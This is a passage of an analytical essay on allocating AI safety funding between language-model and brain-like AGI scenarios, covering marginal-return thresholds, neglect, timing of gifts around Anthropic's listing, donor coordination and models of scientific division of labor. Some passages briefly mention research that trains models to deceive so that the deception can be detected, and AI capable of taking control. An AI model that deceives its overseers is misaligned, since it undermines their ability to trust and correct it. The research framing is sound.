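If A has 20 times as much relevant work as B, the right-hand side is 1/20 raised to the power η. B then needs more than 5% of A's weight when η = 1, about 22% when η = 0.5, and 0.25% when η = 2. If progress is equally valuable in both scenarios and A and B are the only possibilities, these weights correspond to probabilities for B of about 4.8%, 18% and 0.25%.

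The ratio of 20 to 1 is plausible. About 530 people on the staff list do work that depends on language models, and 14 work on theory or brain-like AI, which is 38 to 1. But some of the language-model work would help in B too. If 2.5% of it carries over, it adds the equivalent of about 13 people to B, and the ratio falls to roughly 20 to 1. The ratio can't be higher than 1 divided by the fraction that carries over, however few specialists B has.

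| Language-model work that carries over to B | Ratio of A to B | Weight B needs, η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 to 1 | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| 2.5% | 20 to 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

A person can therefore think scenario B fairly likely and still prefer to fund work on scenario A, if enough of that work would also be useful in B. Someone who thinks almost none of it would be useful in B should fund work on B even if they consider B much less likely.

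The test also assumes that a dollar buys equally good research in both scenarios. Levin pointed out in Multiplier that researchers studying a distant scenario have to speculate about conditions that may differ a lot from the present. If speculation makes each dollar a third as productive, B needs three times as much weight, which is 15% instead of 5% in the 20-to-1 case with η = 1.

All of these thresholds are far below certainty. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes complains that some people don't want to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen. He calls this an "insane bizarro-world reversal of Pascal's Wager". Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies betting on God, whereas these people treat any remaining doubt as a reason to do nothing.

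Even if B passes the test, it may need only a little more funding. If η = 1, A has $400 million of relevant work, B has $20 million, and B has 10% of A's weight, then another $20 million for B is enough.

### Why most researchers work on language models

The best evidence for A is how well language models have done. In December 2025 Byrnes guessed that they would stop improving before reaching AGI as he defines it, and joked that it would happen "any day now". Eleven months later, METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that is hard to reconcile with a plateau. This should lower the probability that a different kind of system transforms the world first.

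Byrnes sets a demanding standard for AGI. His example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. Language models might stall before they can do this. But an AI could automate most AI research, or cause a catastrophe, without being able to run a company for years, so funders shouldn't assume that safety work starts to matter only when AI meets his definition.

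Researchers can also test ideas on language models now. They can train one to deceive, try to detect the deception, and learn within weeks whether their detection method works. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a forum debate from June 2026, one participant said theoretical work was in a slump because it was hard to see how it fitted the way developers now build AI. Developers had built very capable systems by trial and error without a general theory of intelligence, and this participant expected alignment to develop the same way.

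Others disputed the comparison with earlier technologies. People canned food before they knew about germs, but they might not have thought to boil the can on their first try. If a mistake with superintelligent AI would be irreversible, people may need a theory good enough to get it right the first time. This is a reason to want some theory, but it doesn't show that the theory has to be about a different kind of AI.

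Work on language models may also apply to more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, who founded the theory group ARC, wrote in the same debate that lessons from current models would probably remain important. His examples were supervising systems that do work people can't easily check, and understanding how a model's training affects its behavior in new situations. He thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss this work because it might not scale indefinitely.

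Christiano's view carries some weight because he has argued since about 2016 that developers might build AGI without qualitatively new ideas about intelligence, and that alignment research should probably focus most on this possibility. He also thinks ARC's theoretical work is among the most promising. But he was discussing stronger AI in general, and lessons that apply to a much larger language model may not apply to an AI that learns like a brain.

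### How a different kind of AI could still arrive

Byrnes thinks very little would carry over. He argues that language models usually follow instructions sensibly because they learned mostly by imitating what people wrote, but that imitation doesn't enable them to work things out far beyond what people already know. In his view, a system that learned mainly from rewards would lack both this limit and the good behavior.

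He also doubts that interpretability would be enough. Even if researchers could understand one entry in a brain-like system's model of the world, there would be millions more, and all would keep changing as the system learned. A company that paused its AI to inspect every change could lose to one that didn't.

The gap between the two kinds of AI may be smaller than Byrnes thinks. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models on many tasks, so imitation explains less of what these models can do than it used to. Byrnes's colleague Seth Herd argues in *My research agenda and work* that the most likely route to AI capable of taking control is a language model with added systems for continuous learning and managing its own work. Herd considers this the most important kind of AI to align, but accepts that something like Byrnes's brain-like AI could overtake it. If Herd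 is right, research on how goals change as an AI keeps learning would help in both scenarios.

Language models could also produce their own replacement. Once they automate AI research, they may find a better way to learn that makes current safety methods obsolete. Suppose there is an 80% chance that language models automate AI research and a 25% chance that they then produce such a successor before people have made the decisive choices. B then has a 20% chance through this route alone, and A has a 60% chance. If progress is equally valuable in both, B has a third of A's weight, far more than 5%.

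But the same AI researchers could work on making the successor safe. If they contributed the equivalent of $200 million of safety work to each scenario in time, A's total would rise from $400 million to $600 million and B's from $20 million to $220 million. With η = 1, B would then need 37% of A's weight to pass the test and would narrowly fail. B would pass easily if the successor arrived before anyone, human or AI, had time to study it. The value of working on B now depends on whether automated safety research can keep pace with automated capabilities research.

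### When neglect is a bad sign

A scenario with few supporters may be a good funding opportunity, or other people may have had good reasons to leave it alone. If 10 of 100 obscure research ideas deserve funding, and careful funders pass over three of the good ideas and 81 of the bad ones, then only three of the 84 neglected ideas are good, or less than 4%. If the funders barely look and pass over eight of the good ideas and the same 81 bad ones, 9% of the neglected ideas are good, close to the original 10%. So it helps to find out whether anyone competent examined the idea, and what they concluded.

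CORAL's failed appeal on Manifund is weak evidence that funders judged the work poor. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving, UK AISI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of Kosoy's approach. These funders evidently thought some of the work was worth funding, but that doesn't show whether they would have funded a larger group. A prospective donor should ask Kosoy which of them considered funding a third researcher, then ask those funders why they didn't.

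People may also neglect a scenario because they think it is unlikely. To check whether they are right, a funder can ask several forecasters, including some with no stake in the answer, how probable the scenario is and what evidence should appear within two years if it is becoming more likely. The funder can also look at the track record of the scenario's supporters. Byrnes's guess about a language-model plateau has done badly so far, which should make him less confident that language models will fall short. It has less bearing on what would happen if someone built brain-like AI.

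Others may think the scenario is likely enough but hard to influence. Agent foundations lost its largest group when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed a team of ten in 2024. Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the institute still has a very small alignment team but now mainly tries to gain more time to solve the problem. In the comments on *What just happened*, an early contributor to agent foundations wrote that the subject had little connection to the AI that companies were building, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter replied that only a few people had ever come close to seriously attempting a theory of intelligence like the theories in physics.

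The lack of results from a dozen people doesn't show that a hundred would fail. But when a contributor sees little connection between the work and real AI, a funder should ask how its results would reach developers. For his own work, Byrnes expects the builders of brain-like AI to find that their reward functions stop working as the system gets more capable, and then to search the literature for better ones. He admits that they would have to notice the problem before it is too late. A funder could describe a successful result to several AI developers and ask what they would do differently if they had it.

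A theory that explains how intelligence works could also do harm, because it could help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. If the harm might be as large as the benefit, the weight of progress in that scenario is close to zero, and funding the work is a poor use of money however neglected it is.

Finally, people may think the work should wait. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come earlier or later. Testing a reward function might have to wait, because nobody can test one on a learning algorithm that doesn't exist, but researchers have to start learning the subject earlier. Byrnes spent years on a rough account of how the brain produces human social instincts before he turned to the alignment problem directly in 2025. A funder can separate the two kinds of work by asking what would be lost if each started three years later.

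Scenarios are sometimes neglected for reasons that have little to do with their merits. Newcomers learn methods that employers already use, and a paper with an experiment is easier to judge than a half-finished theory. Christiano defended everyday work on current models, but he also thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists predictably underrate foundational research. That defense makes his opinion more persuasive than the same complaint from someone who opposes experiments on language models.

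### How small errors create false bargains

When a scenario is unlikely, a small mistake about its probability can change a funding decision. Estimating 65% for a scenario whose true probability is 60% raises its weight by only a twelfth, but estimating 6% for one whose true probability is 1% makes its weight six times too high. With funding at 20 to 1 and η = 1, the less likely scenario then appears to pass the test, though a dollar spent on it would do only about a fifth as much good as one spent on A. At η = 2, a dollar spent on it would do about four times as much good as one spent on A, even at its true probability.

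Searching for neglected scenarios makes such errors more likely. Suppose a funder examines 20 scenarios, each with a true weight of 1% of A's, and its estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of about three (the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three). The chance that at least one scenario will appear to have more than 5% of A's weight is about 77%. The funder would probably choose the scenario with the highest estimate, which is also likely to have the largest error.

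An independent estimate reduces this problem. Suppose one funder gives a neglected scenario 8% of A's weight, and an equally trustworthy forecaster who didn't pick the scenario gives it 1%. A simple compromise is the geometric mean, √(8 × 1), or about 2.8%. When η = 1, that passes at a ratio of 38 to 1 but fails at 20 to 1, so the funder should next find out how much existing work would carry over.

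Adding one or two researchers on brain-like AI would cost well under $1 million a year and make the work less dependent on one person. The new researchers could also test Byrnes's claim that little would carry over from language-model work, for example by identifying which methods fail on AI agents that keep learning from rewards. Their findings would help funders decide whether a program costing tens of millions of dollars makes sense.

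## When to give, and how to respond to other funders

A funder who decides to support a neglected scenario can spend the money this year or save it for later. The rule of equal marginal returns applies to this choice too. If a dollar would do more good in 2026 than in 2028, the funder should spend it in 2026. How much good it would do in 2028 depends heavily on how much everyone else will be spending by then.

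### Why expected money favors giving now

In December 2025, when Anthropic was still privately owned, Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors should give sooner because the company's employees might soon give a lot. Kaufman usually gives away half of his income, and he was considering dipping into savings to give more. He imagined having $200,000 for a charity that would get $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. Splitting his gift evenly between the two years would leave the charity with $1.1 million and then $10.1 million, while giving it all in the first year would leave it with $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 would therefore add 9% to the first year's budget but only 1% to the second year's.

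If returns depend on each year's budget and η = 1, that $100,000 does 8.7 times as much good in the first year as in the second. With η = 0.5 it does about three times as much, and with η = 2 about 76 times as much. At η = 1, waiting would be equally good only if the $100,000 grew to about $909,000 within a year.

This calculation treats each year's spending separately. If only the total spent before AI arrives matters, as in the sample count, the charity's $11.2 million does as much good either way. Kaufman told a commenter that his argument was less about diminishing returns than about projects doing much better with smoother funding.

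According to Coefficient Giving, smooth funding helps because organizations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money arriving in two years. Suppose an organization can at most double its budget each year. If it spends $1 million in 2026, it can use up to $2 million in 2027 and $4 million in 2028. If an early donor raises its 2026 budget to $2 million, those limits become $4 million and $8 million, so it can use another $6 million of later donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing in a similar way. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, and Pollard reported that GiveDirectly had secured investment in 2026 for a supply chain that could deliver many more phones.

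Kaufman's argument for giving early gets weaker as large funders act on it. One commenter on his post thought the biggest funders should already have moved money out of the years when it would do the least good, which would leave small donors little to gain by hurrying. Coefficient Giving has since sped up. Berger said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. If other donors give Kaufman's charity $5 million in the first year instead of $1 million, his extra $100,000 does only about twice as much good that year as the next.

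The argument also applies only to work that the new donors will support. Another commenter expected Anthropic's stock market listing to bring money for interpretability but probably none for groups that want to pause AI development. If so, someone who gives to a pause campaign can't expect new donations to make later gifts less useful, though they may have other reasons to give soon, such as an approaching vote.

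### What a donor gains by waiting

A donor who waits can learn more about which scenario is coming. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated the value of this knowledge using two forecasts of AI's arrival, with medians of 2027 and 2039. In his model, a funder who goes from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changes its spending to match, does about 40% more good. A funder who goes the other way does about 20% more. Responding to changes in confidence of less than 10 percentage points adds almost nothing, because the best spending plan hardly changes.

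Waiting makes sense when a specific piece of evidence could overturn the plan. For example, a small test of whether current safety methods carry over to brain-like AI could overturn the plan for a large program on brain-like AI safety. A funder would gain little by waiting for forecasters to move the median date by six months.

The donor can also invest the money while waiting, but may lose the chance to use it if AI arrives first. If investments grow by 8.5% a year and there is a 20% chance that AI arrives during the year, a dollar held back has an expected value of 1.085 × 0.8, or about 87 cents. Leaving aside changes in other people's spending, waiting is better than giving now only if the chance of arrival that year is below about 8%.

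Other people's spending matters most for donors who hold shares in AI companies. Suppose one donor has $1 million of AI stock for a cause, and the cause's other donors have $99 million of the same stock. If the price doubles and η = 1, the first donor's $2 million adds only as much progress to a $198 million field as the $1 million would have added to a $99 million one. If the price halves, the donor has less to give when each dollar does more. Investments that do well when AI companies do badly would be more useful to such a donor, even if they earned less on average.

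### What a 2022 model recommended

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to weigh all these considerations together. Their model has one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies develop AI, and the rest grows. Past research slowly becomes outdated, and influence fades faster, losing half its value in less than three years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AI arrives. The chance of success rises slowly with preparedness at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates.

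Cook and Corlouer assumed that a year's research progress is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, and growth in influence to spending raised to the power 0.2 (η = 0.7 and 0.8 in the notation used here). In their model, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year, so it is better to spread money over several years unless AI is likely to arrive first.

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. At the time, the community was spending at most 3%. The table gives the approximate yearly rates for the rest of the 2020s.

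| Median arrival date | Easy problem | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Short timelines raise the spending rate at every level of difficulty, but the effect of a hard problem depends on the timeline. If AI is coming soon, a hard problem raises the rate, because the funder has to spend quickly to have much chance of success. If AI is decades away, a hard problem lowers the rate, because the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

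The model's inputs, around 40 in all, were mostly guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of pace was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterward. These results support spending faster than the community did in 2022, but give much less support to a rate of 35%.

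Cook and Corlouer's starting figure of $4 billion was soon out of date. They based it on an estimate that people in effective altruism had $32.3 billion and would put about 15% of it into AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Without his money, the same method gives about $2.3 billion.

Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for 2026 are more than a quarter of the $4 billion that the model assumed for the whole field. How fast a rate that is depends on which pledges count as capital. If donors now have $20 billion that will eventually go to AI safety, $1 billion is only 5% of it. Forecasts have also moved earlier than the model's shortest timeline, which supports a rate near the top of the range. But Cook and Corlouer assumed that spending in the last months before AI arrives would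 produce hardly any extra research. If funders can pay AI systems to do research in those months, holding some money back is a better idea than it looked in 2022.

The model has only one funder, so it can't show how to respond to others. Cook and Corlouer considered its poor treatment of outsiders' research its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. They added a flow of new donors in preliminary tests and doubted that it would change their advice much. But a single funder can pool all the money and plan for the total, while a small donor in Kaufman's position takes the total as given and chooses the year in which a gift will add most to it.

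### When expected money doesn't arrive

Bankman-Fried's collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, which he had set up in 2022 to make grants for the long-term future. It had awarded perhaps $150–200 million, according to a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from December 2025. Some grantees returned money they had already received, either voluntarily or in settlements with FTX's bankruptcy estate.

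Under the same post, another commenter cited the economist Philip Trammell's advice that philanthropists should save for more important times, and thought that following it might have preserved much of the FTX money. But unspent grants were especially vulnerable to being reclaimed. Saving protects a field only if the donor's wealth is sound and the money has safely left the donor's control.

An organization that expects a large increase in funding can prepare for it without risking its survival. Suppose a group spends $4 million a year and sees a 50% chance that new donors will raise this to $12 million. It could hire 20 people immediately and hope the money comes. Or it could hire two managers, write the job descriptions and agree on what the larger team would do, at a cost of perhaps $500,000. If the money comes, the group may reach full size six months later under the second plan than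 under the first. If it doesn't, the group will still have two useful managers and won't have to lay off 20 people.

Too much caution can also do harm. One reader of Kaufman's post guessed a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public and only a 30% chance that it would by the end of 2028. Kaufman cited a prediction market with a median date of June 2027. Anthropic listed in November 2026, at about five times the $300 billion valuation he had mentioned. A charity that had ignored the possibility of a listing would have lost a year of preparation.

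The size of the donations is still uncertain after the listing. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge using the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the public offering price made the same pledge worth $112 billion. Canelakes reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on their third day of trading. By early December they had reached a record high, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026).

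Some of the promised money would change even more than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund, which started with 5%, for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the first 50% rise takes the fund to 7%, its stake will be worth 2.1 times its baseline value.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that the share price could also fall over the next year as insiders become able to sell billions more shares. Employees and founders will become able to turn their pledges into cash during the same period. Charities that expect gifts from several Anthropic donors should treat them as one uncertain source, since a fall in the price would shrink all the gifts at once.

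### Ten donors and one gap

Even if all the money arrives, a few large donors can overfund a scenario just as a crowd of small ones can. Suppose a scenario has $300 million, and each extra dollar does more good there than elsewhere until the total reaches $600 million. Ten donors with $100 million each notice the $300 million gap. Each gives everything to help fill it, adding $1 billion between them and bringing the total to $1.3 billion.

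One unit here is the good that $1 million does elsewhere, assuming that returns elsewhere stay level. With η = 1, a donor who expected to give alone would have predicted about 173 units from its $100 million. In fact, the ten gifts produce about 880 units in total, or 88 each. The donors would have done better to ignore the gap and give all their money elsewhere, which would have produced 1,000 units. The best plan would have been to put $300 million into the scenario and $700 million elsewhere, for about 1,116 units.

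Each donor could avoid this by giving $30 million to the scenario and $70 million elsewhere, but only if it knows there are ten of them and trusts the rest to do the same. A donor that expects the others to rush in may give nothing. If all ten reason this way, the gap stays open, and they will all again have reason to fund the scenario when they see the next year's figures.

If the donors don't communicate, each could decide at random, with a 30% chance of giving its whole $100 million. On average the scenario would then get the right amount. But there would be a 3% chance that nobody gives and a 15% chance that at least five donors do, exceeding what the scenario needs by at least $200 million. Talking to each other beforehand would cost the donors much less than either mistake.

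### How scientists divide between methods

Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem among researchers. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives an individual the better chance of success. Every chemist sensibly picks it, and the structure has still not been found.

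In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that at most one method can succeed. With N workers in all, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other, and k is 0.05. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is about 60%. Under the formula, 57 people use it and 43 use the other, which raises the chance to 83%. If k is 0.005, extra workers help so slowly that even 100 people don't exhaust the better method, and all of them should use it.

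Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of workers. If each method can reach its full potential with less than half the workforce, the community should staff both fully. If each needs the whole workforce or more, the community should choose the better one. For AI scenarios, this supports funding a small but complete team on an unpopular approach, when the field can afford it, instead of a few separate part-time grants.

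Someone still has to work on the less promising method. Kitcher pointed to the few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents. He thought the scientific community benefited from their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them. He also asked whether scientists with less noble motives, such as wanting fame, might serve the community better than those who pursue the most likely theory.

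Suppose the first chemist to find the structure gets all the credit, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being first. As more chemists use the X-ray method, each one's chance of winning with it falls, and some ambitious chemists switch to the other method. In the example above, they stop switching when about 72 use the better method and 28 use the other. The chance of success is then 81%, nearly as high as with the best division.

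*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first is a way of dividing resources among research programs. The rule works best when a second success adds little to the first, as is usually the case with a second proof of a theorem. But a second independent test of a method for detecting deceptive AI could be very valuable, so rewarding only the first team would leave too few people checking results.

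Funders have a weaker incentive to spread out than Kitcher's ambitious chemists do, so donors who care about their reputations may crowd together even more than scientists. Ten foundations can each take credit for supporting the same successful laboratory, but a foundation that supports an obscure group and fails has nobody to share the blame with.

Competition for credit can also draw too many people to the best problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that a competitive market puts too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns, and that researchers tackle good problems too soon. A draft of the paper, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017), attributes this to nobody owning an unsolved problem. A newcomer reduces the other researchers' chances of winning and duplicates some of their costs, but bears neither loss. The newcomer also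 ignores the value of leaving the problem for somebody to solve later.

In an extreme case, crowding can cancel the whole advantage of working on a good problem. Suppose solving a popular problem is worth $10 million, and each researcher could produce $500,000 of value on ordinary problems. If researchers share the $10 million equally on average, they keep joining until there are 20 of them, each expecting $500,000. The group then produces no more than it would have on ordinary problems. If five people could have solved the popular problem just as well, the other 15 could have produced another $7.5 million elsewhere.

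The future value of an unsolved problem depends on when AI arrives. If it arrives in 2046, researchers can leave a good problem until 2035 and lose little. If it arrives in 2028, they may not get another chance to solve it, so rushing to solve the best problems now is less wasteful.

### Publishing plans and funding in stages

Donors can prevent much of the overshooting by telling one another what they plan to give before they commit. A useful announcement would name the scenario, the amount, the year of payment and the conditions. The ten donors in the example could each promise up to $100 million, with payments reduced proportionally if the promises total more than $300 million. Each would then pay $30 million, and none would have to guess what the others were planning.

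Some donors have good reasons to keep their giving plans private. Commenters on Kaufman's post suggested that Anthropic employees might avoid discussing theirs because doing so could reveal something about the company's plans or attract too many requests for money. A trusted adviser could collect the figures privately and publish only the total for each scenario. Funders should still expect some donors to announce less than they could give in the hope that others will pay, so the totals can help predict how much each scenario will receive but can't settle who ought to contribute.

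Paying in stages limits the damage if the plans turn out to be wrong. If the $300 million gap would take three years to fill, donors can pay $100 million in the first year and re-estimate the gap before paying more. Later payments should depend partly on the grantee's progress and partly on whether other money has arrived. But an organization can't recruit good people with only a few months of secure funding. Each payment should include a reserve, perhaps $3 million for a group that spends $6 million a year, so that staff can finish their projects or find other jobs if the next payment doesn't come. Donors who promise a fixed sum while holding volatile shares should sell enough of them as soon as they can to cover the promise.

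Donors can also divide the work according to what each is free to fund. One commenter noted that much of the pledged Anthropic equity will go to organizations with charitable status, which face legal limits on political work. Individuals with unrestricted money can do more by supporting campaigns that those pledges can't fund. Donors without a stake in AI companies are well suited to fund independent scrutiny of them. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* feared that groups would hesitate to criticize the industry if they hoped for money from its employees. The commenter suggested that groups disclose how much they receive from such donors and limit the share of their budgets that comes from them.

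It also makes sense for funders to divide the work by expertise. A funder who knows Chinese research institutions can judge proposals from them that would take an American generalist months to investigate. If five funders each take one neglected area and share their findings, all five areas get a careful look. But no area should depend entirely on one funder's opinion, since a good team that funder rejects would have nowhere else to apply. Leaving perhaps a fifth of each budget for grants outside the funder's own area would give such teams a second chance.

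Fields with few people need money before the large donations arrive. Early grants should go to whatever takes longest to develop, such as experienced supervisors, evaluators who understand the subject and a first working team. A field of three researchers that receives $50 million in 2028 will probably waste much of it. If the field receives $2 million a year from 2026 and grows to 15 people, it can use more of the $50 million well. If the large donations never come, it still has a team that one medium-sized foundation could support.

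Finally, funders should decide in advance when to recount the available funding. The limits on selling Anthropic shares should end by mid-May 2027 for most employees and by November for the founders, so June and December of that year would be good times to do it. Funders should also recount if a forecast changes by more than about 10 percentage points or a large donor enters or leaves. Each time, they can replace promised sums with money that has actually reached charities, update the scenario weights and work out where the next dollar would do the most good. They should include grants that others have approved but not yet paid, or all ten donors may again respond to a gap that has already been filled.
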